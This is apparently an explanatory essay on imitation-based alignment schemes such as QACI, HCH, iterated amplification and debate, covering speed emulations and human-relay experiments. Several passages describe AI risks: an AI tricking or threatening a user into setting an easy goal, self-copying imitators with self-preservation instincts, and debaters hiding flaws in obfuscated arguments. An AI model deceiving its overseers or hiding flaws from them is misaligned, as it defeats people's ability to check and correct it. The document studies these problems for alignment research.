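If an imitator only predicts, it has no score to raise, so it gains nothing when the lawyer picks an easy standard. A quantilizer brings back some of that incentive, within its 1/q limit, because it favors contracts that score well. The 2011 warning still applies to an imitator if its designer defines the lawyer as the simplest program that fits a set of scans.

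### A thousand times faster

A designer can leave the lawyer in the real office and speed up the lawyer's mind, which avoids the need for a hypothetical in which the lawyer is sealed off. Bostrom calls a system that does what a human does, but much faster, a *speed superintelligence*, and his simplest example is an emulation on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes a passage in which an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

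In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson tries to forecast a society of emulations, and he expects a typical one to run about 1,000 times faster than a person. At that speed, an emulation given an hour for a task would have about 42 days to think, and the outside world would seem correspondingly slower to it.

| Event | Outside clock | How long it feels at 1,000 times speed |
|---|---|---|
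| A message crosses an ocean and a reply comes back | 0.1 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Someone says one word | 0.4 seconds | nearly 7 minutes |
| A phone call | 10 minutes | 1 week |
| The miller replies the next morning | 12 hours | 16 months |
| A crop of spring wheat grows | 4 months | 333 years |

Bostrom also imagines a friend dropping a teacup, which a mind running at 10,000 times human speed would watch fall for several hours. A fall from table height takes about 0.4 seconds, so it would last a little over an hour for that mind.

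The fast lawyer is still isolated, because colleagues seem to speak only one word every seven minutes, though 42 days of this is much easier to bear than a century. Other fast minds and a suitable body would help. *Superintelligence 5*, an earlier guide from the same reading group, mentions being very tiny or virtual as partial remedies for a slow world. Hanson likewise matches faster minds with smaller bodies, because small limbs move more quickly. He also expects emulations to crowd into a few dense cities, because even light-speed signals become annoyingly slow over long distances.

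None of this speeds up the miller. Suppose a contract normally takes 100 hours, of which the lawyer spends 90 thinking and 10 waiting for answers. At s times normal speed, it takes

10 + 90/s hours.

With s = 1,000, this is 10 hours and 5 minutes. The bakery gets its contract about ten times sooner, and running the emulation even faster would barely help. The lawyer experiences the 10 hours of waiting as almost 14 months. Pausing the emulation between messages would spare the lawyer the boredom but wouldn't get the contract to the bakery any sooner.

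If the bakery keeps the original deadline of 100 hours, the fast lawyer can use the other 90 for 90,000 hours of thought, which is more than ten years. But the miller still answers the same number of questions. If the miller answers ten, the ordinary lawyer has nine hours to think about each answer, while the fast lawyer has about a year and can read a lot into a single email.

Speed reduces some mistakes but not others. The lawyer will find the missing clause about failed harvests by rereading the draft and testing it against old cases. But rereading won't reveal that the miller's only truck is about to break down, so the lawyer has to ask the miller. Emulating the miller too would let them talk at full speed, but the emulated miller would know no more about the truck than the real one did when scanned.

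Experiments have the same problem. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, recalled that the first prize-winning experiment mostly meant putting a sheet on a surface, attaching a few wires and measuring. By the time of the comment, a publishable experiment might mean stacking graphene, boron nitride and more graphene without a short circuit, wiring the stack in exact places and then destroying the surface underneath it, without leaving any dirt. A faster mind could plan this in minutes, but the stacking would take as long as before. The thesis that Bostrom imagines a fast mind writing in an afternoon would therefore have to be in a field like philosophy or pure mathematics.

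Still, the fast lawyer has advantages over the one in the sealed century. The bakery is real and the lawyer knows it, and an actual miller sends the replies, even if they arrive slowly. Each task can also start from the same saved copy of the lawyer, so that no copy lives through more than 42 days. If one copy worked without a break instead, it would live through a thousand years for every calendar year, and its values would have far longer to drift.

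### Human skills at greater scale

Speed is also one reason a system trained to imitate humans could become much more capable than they are, contrary to a common hope. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) give several reasons in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Developers train language models on almost everything people have written, so a model can draw on more knowledge than any single person has. It can also use software tools and write new ones. Computers can search through possibilities faster than any human, as the Go program AlphaGo did. And a developer can run millions of copies, which exchange information much faster than people can. Bengio and colleagues think that self-replication alone may be enough to take an imitator past human ability.

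Their argument is convincing about capability, but not all of it applies to an imitator of one lawyer. The breadth comes from imitating millions of authors, and a designer who wants only the lawyer can do without it. Speed, tools and copying depend on the hardware and on what the designer allows, so they are available whoever the demonstrator is. Imitation limits what the system can produce from one hour of the lawyer's thought, but not how many of those hours it can get through in a given time.

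Bengio and colleagues see this mainly as a danger. Imitated people have goals, and an agent with superhuman abilities could be a serious threat even if it had only an ordinary human's moral flaws and instinct for self-preservation. This weakens the historical case for trusting copies of people, because would-be conquerors have had to sleep and persuade others to help them. A fast imitator with a million copies of itself would have less need to do either.

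The same point applies to a constant harm rate. Suppose an ordinary lawyer writes 200 contracts a year and does serious harm in one contract per million, or once every 5,000 years. An imitator that writes equally good contracts 1,000 times faster does serious harm once every five years if it has enough clients, and 1,000 such imitators do so 200 times a year. A designer can avoid this increase by using the extra speed for more thought per contract instead of more contracts, but then has to worry about how the extra thought affects the lawyer.

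## Many short sittings joined in a chain or a tree

A designer who worries that a lawyer might not stay sane or keep the same values through a century of work can split the century among lawyers who each work for a few days at most. In a chain, each lawyer takes over the notes of the one before. In a tree, each lawyer passes smaller questions to copies, who can pass on smaller questions still. The predictor's task also looks easier, because a designer can record a real lawyer at work for a day.

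### The same day, over and over

Tamsin Leake of Orthogonal, an alignment research group, designed a chain called *question-answer counterfactual interval* (QACI). Before anyone launches the AI, a computer actually fills a large file with random data and shows it to a person, who has a fixed period, say a day, to save a second file in reply. The real reply hardly matters because the first file is gibberish, but the designer can now ask what the person would have replied if that file had contained a question.

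Suppose the person is the bakery's lawyer, and the hypothetical file contains a request for a flour contract. The lawyer works on it all day and saves some notes. The hypothetical then restarts from the same morning, with the notes in place of the random data. The lawyer doesn't remember writing them, but reads them, works for the day and saves something better. Because every sitting starts from that morning, the lawyer never ages more than a day, however long the chain is. In *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, Leake ends the chain when a reply opens with an agreed phrase meaning that the person has finished.

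Only the file carries over from one round to the next. One version of the plan uses a file of one gigabyte, which holds about 170 million words. At 250 words a minute, the lawyer can read 120,000 words in an eight-hour day, or less than a thousandth of a full file. Early lawyers should therefore write an index, and perhaps some software that later lawyers can run and extend.

Leake wants to use the chain to set an AI's goal. The chain starts with a request for an action that would save the world and ends with a reply containing a formula that scores every action open to the AI. The AI then looks for the action with the highest score. Leake sees this as a way to implement Yudkowsky's CEV. As with Christiano's 2012 proposal, the h/q limit on harm doesn't apply. A designer who prefers imitation could use the same chain and have the last lawyer hand over a contract instead of a formula.

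The day comes before the launch because an AI that could ask a living user questions might trick or threaten the user into setting an easy goal. It can't do this to someone in the past, and it doesn't write the hypothetical questions either, since the designer writes the first and the lawyers write the rest. But the goal then depends on what one person was like on one day. Leake answers that a reasonable person would ask for a world in which people can go on working out what they value, rather than list the tastes of that day.

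Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, try to state all this mathematically without describing the person. They consider every universe that a computer program could generate and look for the random file in each, using a pair of programs. The first separates the state of the world into the file and everything else, and the second puts the world back together with a different file of the same length. They give more weight to short, fast programs and to replacements that leave the world's past nearly unchanged. The altered world then runs forward until the person saves a reply, which is identified by its digital signature.

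The random file works as an address. Christiano's 2012 definition needed enough brain data to specify a person, but here the AI only has to work out whom the file points to. It can then learn about that person by any means, including asking them. An attacker might copy the file elsewhere to misdirect the AI, so Leake and Persson choose the candidates that are closest in time. It is hard to say whether this is enough. One critic doubted that the mathematics of "what would have happened" is developed enough to support the plan, and Leake and Persson only sketch several of their functions.

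The lawyer can also infer at once that the day is hypothetical, because real random data never spells out a request for a contract. In the 2012 proposal, the same discovery might have spoiled a long life of thought. This version seems much safer, because the person has agreed to the plan beforehand and has to put up with the strange situation for only a day.

Ordinary accidents may be a bigger problem in a chain of thousands of rounds. Another critic imagined the person going for a walk and getting hit by a truck, or knocking coffee onto the keyboard and sending nonsense to the next round. Someone else in the hypothetical world might build a dangerous AI that day and take control of the reply. A defender of the plan suggested asking a thousand slightly different versions of each question and discarding garbled replies. That would filter out nonsense caused by spilled coffee, but the defender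 admitted it probably wouldn't stop a hostile AI.

### Handing over to tomorrow's self

Christiano's later version of indirect normativity is also a chain, but the people in it grow older. It appears in an appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. The report is about training an AI to tell people truthfully what it knows, even when they can't check. The appendix assumes this problem is solved, at least for questions that people can understand, and discusses how the AI should then choose its actions.

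Each person in the chain chooses someone to take over. You might choose between two possible versions of yourself tomorrow, one if the AI locks the door tonight and one if it doesn't. The AI tells you truthfully what happens to each, and you pick one because the other has missed a meal. You don't try to work out what your choice will mean for the distant future. The AI then predicts whom the person you picked would choose in the same way, and the chain continues like this for a very long time. Finally, the AI takes the action that the last person in the chain would like best.

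By default, you hand over to yourself a day later, but you can choose someone else if you are about to die or know a wiser person. The chain can therefore last for many generations without anyone living longer than usual. Values can drift, and small errors at each step could add up to a bad result. *Eliciting latent knowledge* accepts this risk because people already take it in ordinary life. Their choices today affect who they will be tomorrow, and they have to hope that the process ends well.

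Christiano replaced the 2012 version partly because its definition was very abstract and its hypothetical people were very strange. The new version asks only for predictions that the AI should find fairly easy. These include simple predictions about people, such as whether they would mind missing a meal, and the predictions about power and resources that any AI would need to make if it wanted power for itself. Christiano also wanted to avoid mathematical questions too complex for people to work through, because a method for eliciting an AI's knowledge might not be able to elicit the answers.

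The AI doesn't have to predict the opinions of people in the far future in detail. It can keep people safe, gather resources useful for many purposes, and wait for people to decide how to use them. Like the 2012 version, the chain is therefore much more practical as a goal than as a source of contracts.

One critic pointed out that a chain of favorite successors may lead to very unlikely worlds, which a power-seeking AI would have no reason to understand. The critic also asked how the last person could judge an action taken today. If the AI imagines a copy of that person and explains the situation, the copy knows that it is hypothetical. Christiano replied that the AI should ask people only what they want for their own future, and choose a different course today if it finds that it couldn't provide what they want. He admitted that someone who discovers a mistake the AI made years ago may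 keep quiet about it, because correcting the mistake would mean that they never exist.

Daily checks can also miss slow changes. In one of the report's examples, someone who wants more paperclips in the world chooses a ten-second advertisement so cleverly that, five years later, a viewer devotes their life to making paperclips, even though no single day looked wrong. The proposed remedy is for the AI to consider versions of the viewer who saw other advertisements. Nearly all of them care little about paperclips, so the AI should go with the majority.

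But the majority can be wrong. If most slight changes to the air drove people mad too slowly for anyone to notice, averaging over many kinds of air would make madness look like the proper result of reflection. The report therefore adds a preference for conditions close to those people are adapted to. A designer who averages over many imagined centuries of the lawyer's life needs the same precaution, since the lawyer may go wrong in most of them.

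### Considered judgment as a fixed point

In *Implementing our considered judgment*, on Arbital, Christiano defined a tree that lets a system answer questions by imitation. Suppose the lawyer has a few days to answer a question and can use all the normal tools, such as books, computers and conversations with friends. The lawyer also has a machine, J, that immediately answers any question. Questions and answers are computer files of up to a gigabyte.

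Let R(J) be the lawyer's answers to every possible question when J is available to help. R(J) should be at least as good as J, because the lawyer can always copy J's answer to the original question. If J = R(J), a few more days of thought with J's help would not change any of the answers. J then gives the lawyer's *considered judgment*, which is what the lawyer would answer if they could consult their own considered judgment on every related question.

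Such a J exists, even though its definition is circular. There are only finitely many files of up to a gigabyte, so we can describe J by a finite table that gives the probability of each answer to each question. The set of all such tables is convex, closed and bounded, and R maps every table in the set to a table in the set. A small change to J's probabilities changes the lawyer's probabilities only slightly, since the lawyer can consult J only a limited number of times in a few days. Brouwer's fixed point theorem therefore guarantees that R leaves at least one table unchanged.

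Some entries in the table may have to be probabilities instead of fixed answers. Suppose the lawyer looks up J's answer on whether to include a clause and always gives the opposite answer. If J answers yes with probability p, the lawyer answers yes with probability 1 − p, so only p = 1/2 is stable. If the lawyer instead copies J's answer, every value of p is stable, including those that give terrible advice. Brouwer's theorem shows that considered judgment exists, but not that it is unique or good.

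Christiano's argument that it can be good starts with chess. Suppose the question is whether White can force a win from a certain position. If it is White's turn, the lawyer lists the legal moves, perhaps thirty, asks J whether White wins after each one, and answers yes if J says yes to any of them. If it is Black's turn, the lawyer answers yes only if White wins after every one of Black's legal moves. If the game is already over, the lawyer reads off the result without asking J.

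Now J = R(J) forces every answer to be right, even though no lawyer looks more than one move ahead. J's answers about finished games are right because the lawyer's are. The lawyer is therefore right about positions one move from the end, so J's answers about those are right too. The same reasoning works back to the opening position, so J plays perfect chess.

Repeated positions would invalidate the argument. If two positions lead back to each other, each could count as a win for White because the other does, and J would still equal R(J). The lawyer can prevent this by stating in each question how many moves remain before the game counts as a draw. Every question then depends only on questions with fewer moves left.

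The same approach works for search and for any calculation that advances in small steps. To find the best of a million contracts, the lawyer splits them in half, asks J for the best contract in each half and compares the two. Twenty levels of splitting are enough, and each lawyer makes only one comparison. The lawyer can also ask J how to approach a problem, which evidence to look for, or what the last answer might have missed.

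However, the quantilizer was meant to avoid exactly this kind of search. The search finds the contract that does best in the lawyer's comparisons, which may be excellent or merely very persuasive. Nothing keeps that contract close to what the lawyer would have written in an ordinary week. Imitating a person who has J's help can therefore mean imitating a person who optimizes very hard.

Considered judgment also can't supply missing facts. Christiano's example is the exact weight of Mars, which no amount of consultation will reveal if nobody has the measurements. J's answer may be that someone should do an experiment or, in the lawyer's case, that he should phone the miller about the truck.

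### Training on the questions that come up

Christiano also described how to build J from a very strong predictor. The system keeps a log of questions, each followed by its answer. To get J's answer to a new question, the system adds the question to the end of the log, and the predictor fills in what comes next. J then imitates its demonstrator, the lawyer working with J's help.

In 1% of cases, the system also runs a training session, in which it picks a random question and the lawyer spends a few days answering it with J's help. The system then adds the question and the lawyer's answer to the log. If the predictor is perfect, J gives exactly the answers that the lawyer would give with J's help, so J = R(J). A system that answers 10,000 questions needs about 100 sessions. At three days each, they would take one lawyer most of a year, which is an amount of work a real person can do.

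This first version fails because almost every random file is meaningless. There are about 10^143 possible questions of 100 characters made of letters and spaces. If English carries roughly one bit per character, only about 10^30 of them make sense, which is one in 10^113. A predictor could do very well on random questions and get every meaningful one wrong, and the training sessions would never reveal the errors.

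The lawyer might also behave strangely. Someone who flips 100,000 coins and finds that they spell out a question about scientific method will suspect a trick, and their next move is hard to predict. QACI's lawyer faces the same surprise, but knows about the plan in advance.

Christiano's repair is to let the predictor learn which questions people actually ask, and to train it on those. Every entry in the log now starts with a 0 or a 1. After a 0 comes a question with its answer, and after a 1 comes a question alone. A training session then has four steps:

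1. J answers the user's question, say a request for a flour contract.
2. The system adds a 1 to a copy of the log and has the predictor sample a likely question.
3. The lawyer answers the sampled question with J's help, perhaps asking J what usually goes wrong in bad harvests.
4. The system flips a coin. On heads, it records a 0, the sampled question and the lawyer's answer. On tails, it records a 1 and a random question that J received in step 1 or step 3.

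If the predictor is good, the sampled questions follow the same distribution as the questions J has to answer, including the lawyer's smaller questions. Once the question about bad harvests is in the log, similar questions appear in later sessions, and the lawyer's work on them produces even smaller questions, so training reaches every level of the tree.

The repair works best for common questions. If a vital question comes up once in a million times, the predictor can get it wrong with almost no effect on its average accuracy. A designer would have to add such questions to the sessions deliberately, and so would need to know what they are.

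### HCH and what a machine can learn of it

HCH is a simpler description of much the same idea, using an endless series of perfect imitations. In 2016 Christiano called it the best way he knew to define a person's enlightened judgment precisely, though he granted that it had plenty of problems.

Suppose each lawyer works for a day and asks ten questions, except the lawyers five levels below the first, who work without help. That makes 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,111 sittings, or about 300 years of work. In a chain of the same length, an idea from the first day must survive 111,110 handovers to reach the end, while an idea in the tree needs at most five to reach the top. Because the lowest lawyers work alone, this tree also has no circular questions and only one solution. HCH itself has no lowest level, so it needs the same care as J.

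In basic or *weak* HCH, a copy receives a question, returns an answer and plays no further part. Christiano also defined *strong HCH*, in which the lawyer can hold a long conversation with a copy and include links to other copies in a message. Suppose one copy has spent the day reading about disputes over failed harvests. In weak HCH, the lawyer who drafts the harvest clause may get only a summary of that work, while in strong HCH the drafter can get a link to that copy and ask for details. This makes it much easier to use more material than fits in one message. But a copy that remembers a long conversation is no longer fresh, so strong HCH brings back some of the risk that people change as they work.

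No machine can run the infinite tree, so Christiano distinguished HCH from what a predictor P can learn. He wrote HCHᴾ for P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ. Predicting HCH directly would generally give a better result, but P would have to work out what an endless tree of people would say, which nobody has observed. To train P for HCHᴾ, the designer can record a real person consulting the machine.

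Even HCHᴾ is a kind of ideal, which we can think of as the limit of a sequence of predictors. The first predicts the lawyer working alone, the second predicts the lawyer who can consult the first, and so on. A commenter on Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* noted that each predictor needs its own training, so nobody can ever reach the limit. No predictor in the sequence can be more capable than P, since P produces every answer. Christiano guessed that HCHᴾ would be less capable than P, because P may be able to do things that it can't do by imitating a person.

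*Iterated amplification* is Christiano's practical training scheme based on this sequence. A designer first trains a model to imitate the lawyer's work over one day. In the amplification step, the lawyer takes on harder questions with the help of several copies of the model, which answer smaller questions. In the distillation step, the designer trains a new model to give the lawyer's final answers without going through the smaller questions. The lawyer then works with copies of the new model, and the two steps repeat for as many rounds as the designer's resources allow.

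If the lawyer consults ten copies each time, then after five rounds a single answer from the latest model replaces the whole tree of 111,111 sittings. If the designer records 1,000 days of the lawyer's work for the first model and for each of the five later ones, the total is 6,000 days. That is a small fraction of what the tree would need for one question, and the latest model can then answer any number of questions. Saving this time depends on the accuracy of each model, since a weak copy in an early round gives the lawyer poor help in every later one.

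The designer can also train each model by reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that the lawyer rates highly. Christiano thought this version could probably match the ability of the underlying learner. But it loses much of the safety of imitation, because a model that searches for highly rated answers may find one that misleads the lawyer.

### The four-year-old and the answer that spreads

Christiano's first doubt about considered judgment was that we may not be capable enough to benefit from it. A four-year-old with a few days and a perfect copy of J would still have nothing sensible to say about political economy. An adult with only a few seconds per question would do badly too. A much wiser being might likewise conclude that the process was fine but that we weren't clever enough to use it.

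He replied that there may be a threshold of ability above which someone could reach almost any conclusion that a cleverer person could, only more slowly. This property is often called *universality*. An adult, unlike a child, knows to ask J how to approach a question, and in a few days has time to understand the answer. Such a threshold exists for at least some tasks. In chess, a child would play badly even with J's help, while an adult who can follow the procedure would play perfectly.

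Chess is a very favorable case, however, because it has a known procedure for combining the smaller answers and the lawyer can tell with certainty when a game is over. A good contract depends on judgments about fairness and risk that don't come with such a procedure. Christiano thought a threshold was likely but not certain, and added that even without one, considered judgment might be much wiser than our current judgment. That would be enough to make the lawyer useful, but it wouldn't show that a tree of lawyers can do everything one lawyer could do in a century.

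His second doubt was that a bad answer could spread. Suppose that anyone who reads a file V while working on any question replies with V. If J answers every question with V, then so does the lawyer, and J = R(J). Nobody needs to have written V on purpose, since the equation only requires the answers to agree.

Christiano thought such an extreme case was unlikely. People can answer some questions without consulting J, and it isn't clear that any file could have this effect. But an answer that spreads less reliably could still do great damage, especially if the lawyers search through huge numbers of answers or ask questions in circles.

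Suppose every lawyer reads ten answers, and each bad answer has an independent chance r of making the reader give a bad answer too. If x is the share of bad answers, a stable tree must satisfy

x = 1 − (1 − rx)^10.

With r = 5%, the only solution is x = 0, so the bad answer dies out. With r = 20%, there is a second solution in which about 84% of all answers are bad. The second solution appears once r passes 10%, where each bad answer produces one more bad answer on average.

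Limiting the number of levels gives some protection. With r = 20%, the share of bad answers roughly doubles at each level while it is small. If one lawyer in a billion produces the bad answer unprompted, it is still extremely rare after five levels but becomes the most common answer after about thirty. Iterated amplification with a few rounds is therefore much safer in this respect than searching for the fixed point. Christiano similarly suggested that, if careful checking failed to catch bad answers, he would allow only questions that eventually lead to ones a person can answer without help.

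He was optimistic about checking because it takes little effort with J. Before reading an answer, the lawyer can ask whether there is any reason that seeing it would cause a mistake. The lawyer can also repeat comparisons in different ways and split the work into smaller pieces. This caution makes the system less capable, and a designer in a hurry may skip it. The checks are also answers that the lawyer has to read, and they could be bad too. If the lawyer reads one check for each of the ten answers, there are twenty files to read, and the bad answer dies out only if r is below 5%, so the checks help only if they cut the risk from each file by more than half.

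## Whether short sittings add up to long thought

A tree of one-day lawyers could pass every check for bad answers and still be a poor substitute for one lawyer with a century. Several alignment researchers debated this in 2021. In one of their examples, a baker who knows little law works on a contract with a lawyer who doesn't know the baker's business. A baker who was also a legal expert would probably write a better contract than the two of them together. One researcher suggested that a baker who could study the relevant law for a year might do as well as the expert. Real bakers can't take that long away from their business, but the researcher hoped that iterated amplification, the training scheme based on HCH, could bring the same benefit.

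An obvious objection is that iterated amplification adds people but gives none of them more time. The researcher admitted speaking loosely, and said the hope was that a team of 2^100 copies of the baker (about 10^30) could together draft the contract as well as an expert would. A critic saw no reason to expect HCH to do anything like what a person does by thinking for a long time. Nobody in HCH thinks for long, and the critic thought it looked more like an infinite bureaucracy, in which everyone has underlings they can ask to think briefly.

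Christiano said that if all goes well, you can think of HCH as a person thinking for a long time, but that nobody knows whether all will go well. He also found it unclear what "a human thinking 10,000 years" means, and regarded HCH as one way to make the phrase precise. He pointed out that neither HCH nor a real person who somehow lived for 10,000 years would automatically stay well-intentioned, though people tend to presume that someone who thinks for that long would.

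The two sides disagreed less than it first seemed, because the defenders needed only the weaker claim that a big enough team of non-experts can match an expert. They gave the example of buying a house. With a lot of time, you could visit every neighborhood in hundreds of cities and compare safety, prices and things to do. If you had many copies of yourself instead, you could send one to look at each feature of each neighborhood, have others combine the reports, and run a knockout tournament among the neighborhoods.

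House-hunting can be divided among many copies because a report on one neighborhood is just as useful to someone who has never seen the others. Studying law is harder to divide because each case changes what the baker notices in later ones. The baker therefore learns more from the hundredth case than from the first. A copy who starts fresh each morning reads every case as a beginner, unless someone has managed to write down what the baker learned from the earlier cases.

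### Ten minutes at a time

In late 2018 a research nonprofit tested how well people can pick up each other's thinking from notes. Volunteer programmers worked in relay on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that need both an insight and a working program. Each programmer had ten minutes with a shared document and code editor, and then a new one took over. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

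The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, spent a total of 48 hours on them and solved four. They averaged 72 minutes per problem, which would often have been enough for a single player. The organizers concluded that relay work by inexperienced players is probably less efficient, but they didn't run a proper comparison, and they divided the players among so many problems that only 25 had chains of more than five people.

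One player remembered opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole ten minutes reading it. The same player did well when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Players began to label their notes and cross out dead ends so that others would know what to skip. The longest chain, with 41 players, failed partly because of a mistake in one line of code. Nobody found it because ten minutes wasn't long enough to understand the program.

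Much of this comes from the time limit. Suppose a problem needs 60 minutes of new work and each player spends nine of their ten minutes catching up. Each player then contributes one minute, so the relay takes 60 players and ten hours. The same nine minutes would take up less than 2% of an eight-hour day. Before any relays took place, one defender of HCH predicted that ten minutes would be nearly hopeless for a hard problem, slowing work more than fiftyfold, and would have been more optimistic about thirty minutes. The relay is therefore weak evidence that the approach would fail with a lawyer who has a whole day, although the notes from a project that has been running for decades would also take far more than nine minutes to read.

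Even a lawyer with plenty of time to read will miss things. If each hand-off keeps 99% of what matters, 100 hand-offs keep 0.99^100, or about 37%. A century of one-day sittings has about 36,500 hand-offs. For half of what matters to remain at the end, each hand-off could lose only about one part in 53,000.

This is too gloomy if people can work out again what their predecessors forgot to write down. Suppose each lawyer loses 1% of what matters but also rediscovers 1% of whatever is missing. The share that survives then settles at about half, however long the chain is. If each lawyer rediscovers 10%, it settles at about 92%. A chain should therefore retain most conclusions that any competent lawyer would reach again, but lose many of the rare insights that one lawyer happened to have, which are a large part of what a century of thought is supposed to provide.

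A tree has fewer hand-offs, but each one has to compress more work. In the five-level tree, if each hand-off keeps 99% of an idea, 95% of it gets from the bottom to the top. But the top lawyer reads only ten answers, each summarizing about thirty years of work. A summary would have to be extraordinarily good to keep 99% of what matters in that much work.

### Checking an argument in pieces

Checking might be easier to divide than solving. Ought (2020), the nonprofit behind the relay, tested this in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim, true or not, with smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations to try to undermine each step. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step and estimated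 how likely it was to hold. The argument passed only if every step did.

The experiment used 2,722 judgments and 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the two-level arguments, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. This shows that people who each see one fragment can sometimes catch a false argument about a text they haven't read.

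The result was fragile, though. The judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and Ought chose the rule for combining their estimates after seeing the data. Under two other rules, only 60% of the accepted claims were true. The one-level arguments did almost as well as the two-level ones, with nine true claims and two false ones accepted, so the experiment doesn't show whether accuracy improves as trees get deeper.

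Many of the errors occurred because the fragment lacked necessary context. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats", which sounds like teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature adults. The evidence for this was scattered across the review, so no short quotation could contain it. The same problem is common in contracts. A lawyer who sees only a clause that lets the bakery cancel "on reasonable notice" would think it harmless, even if the definition of reasonable notice forty pages earlier makes it ruinous.

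Rejecting an argument whenever one step fails also rules out a larger share of sound arguments as they get longer. The two-level arguments had about four steps on average. If a sound step passes 81% of the time, independently of the others, a sound argument of that length passes about four times in ten, which is roughly what Ought found. A sound argument of 100 steps would pass less than once in a billion times. For it to pass four times in ten, each step would have to pass more than 99% of the time.

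Language models have shown the same pattern. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, gave nested arithmetic problems to GPT-3, a model from 2020. When the model worked one step at a time, its accuracy was 66% at one level of nesting, 39% at two and 17% at three. When it had to answer directly, its accuracy was 15%, 4% and 2%. Working in steps helped at every level, and by a larger factor on the deeper problems, but errors still built up with each level. Current models solve these problems easily. A more accurate model can go deeper before errors matter, but its chances of getting each step right still multiply together.

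### Flaws that nobody can find

These experiments involve honest mistakes that someone could spot by looking in the right place. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe arguments in which nobody knows where to look for the mistake. They were testing debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. In their tests, people played the AIs. They hoped the judge could assess a long argument without reading all of it, because the honest debater would point to its weakest step.

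Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. The honest debater can prove that the number isn't prime with a standard test that doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, so it must be prime. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but could reliably say which only by factoring the number. Each claim can be split again into smaller ranges, and almost every range the judge checks will contain no factor. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the honest proof must contain an error somewhere.

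Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work, because the honest debater could explain why factoring is hard and checking the proof is easy. But they built similar arguments for every physics question they were studying, including ones about icebergs and a train on a circular track. The dishonest debater supports a wrong answer with a smaller claim that sounds relevant and has about an even chance of being true, then keeps supporting each new claim in the same way. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has made so many false assumptions that almost anything follows from them.

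Barnes and Christiano expect the problem to limit iterated amplification as well as debate, even though the lawyers in HCH aren't trying to fool each other. If a designer trains the lawyers' copies by rewarding persuasive answers, the copies may learn to hide flaws in huge arguments. A tree of perfectly honest lawyers can also produce a huge flawed argument by accident, and the lawyer at the top then has to decide whether to trust it.

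Suppose the argument has a million steps, ten of which are wrong, and any one error is enough to ruin it. A lawyer who checks 1,000 steps at random has about a 1% chance of finding an error. Now suppose the conclusion fails only if at least 10,000 steps are wrong. If that many are wrong, the same 1,000 checks will almost certainly find one. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument of this sort only if it is small enough to search or robust enough to survive many flaws. They believe many important decisions have no argument behind them that meets either condition.

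This matters for the comparison with a single long thinker because experts know a great deal that they can't lay out in steps. Barnes and Christiano note that in many cases an expert can be rightly 90% confident of an answer but unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check. The confidence comes from having seen many examples. A lawyer who has spent forty years on supply contracts may correctly sense that a clause will cause trouble. The long-deliberating lawyer can act on that feeling, but a tree of fresh lawyers would have to turn it into explicit reasons, which might run to a million steps.

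*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the same gap for AI systems. A computation that is short in the form an AI uses can be impossibly long in a form that a human can judge. The natural response is to break the computation into smaller and smaller problems and explore one path through them, but the natural designs run into the obfuscation problem again. Researchers have since designed a form of debate in which the honest side needs about as much computing power as the dishonest side, provided that the answer doesn't depend on tiny changes in how likely the smaller claims are. It is uncertain how often the obfuscation problem will matter in practice. One researcher who takes it seriously sees little sign that it affects modestly superhuman systems yet, and says that most work on splitting up problems has had to deal with more mundane difficulties.

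### An endless office of identical people

The critic who had called HCH a bureaucracy later developed the case in a deliberately one-sided post, replying to supporters who tend to say that HCH's members, unlike real bureaucrats, all want to help. The critic argued that most real bureaucrats are decent people who also want to help, but their offices fail because it is hard to coordinate people and divide work cleanly between them. Companies would make a lot of money if they could combine a lawyer's knowledge with a client's needs as well as a client with legal expertise could, but after centuries of trying they still can't do it reliably.

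An engineer added the example of designing complicated devices. Ten people can design a better device than one, but only because they constantly explain things to each other until each understands much of the whole. The best solution to a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm, and for a chip problem it was sometimes realizing that the customer wanted something else. The engineer thought that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail completely.

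Defenders of HCH replied that economists usually attribute the inefficiency of organizations to people wanting different things, and copies of one person share most of their goals. They also argued that a designer needs to work out a good way of organizing the copies only once, since every copy can use it, whereas a company has to train each employee. They added that after 100 rounds of amplification with two questions per person, the tree is equivalent to an office of 2^100 people, which could use methods that no human office has been large enough to try.

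The critic accepted the point about organizing the copies and thought that someone should test it on people. The critic found the point about size less convincing, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. The critic had also worked at startups where about twenty people mostly shared the same goals and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Someone else described a shared house during the Covid pandemic, where the residents trusted each other completely but spent hours every week negotiating what each could do. They solved this by charging each other a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection. The price helped because nobody knew how much an outing was worth to someone else.

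The house shows that good intentions aren't enough for people to know what others know, but also that a good rule can save a lot of negotiation. Copies of one lawyer would at least know how much the others dislike paperwork, though not what the others had read that day.

Nobody in the dispute denied that some problems split well. Assembly lines divide work into small steps, and a mathematician can check a lemma without knowing why anyone wants it. But a system that relies on splitting has to split every problem and every smaller problem inside it, so one piece that needs long thought by a single mind can block the rest. A contract probably contains such pieces, since someone has to decide whether the whole arrangement is fair to the miller.

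### How a bad answer multiplies

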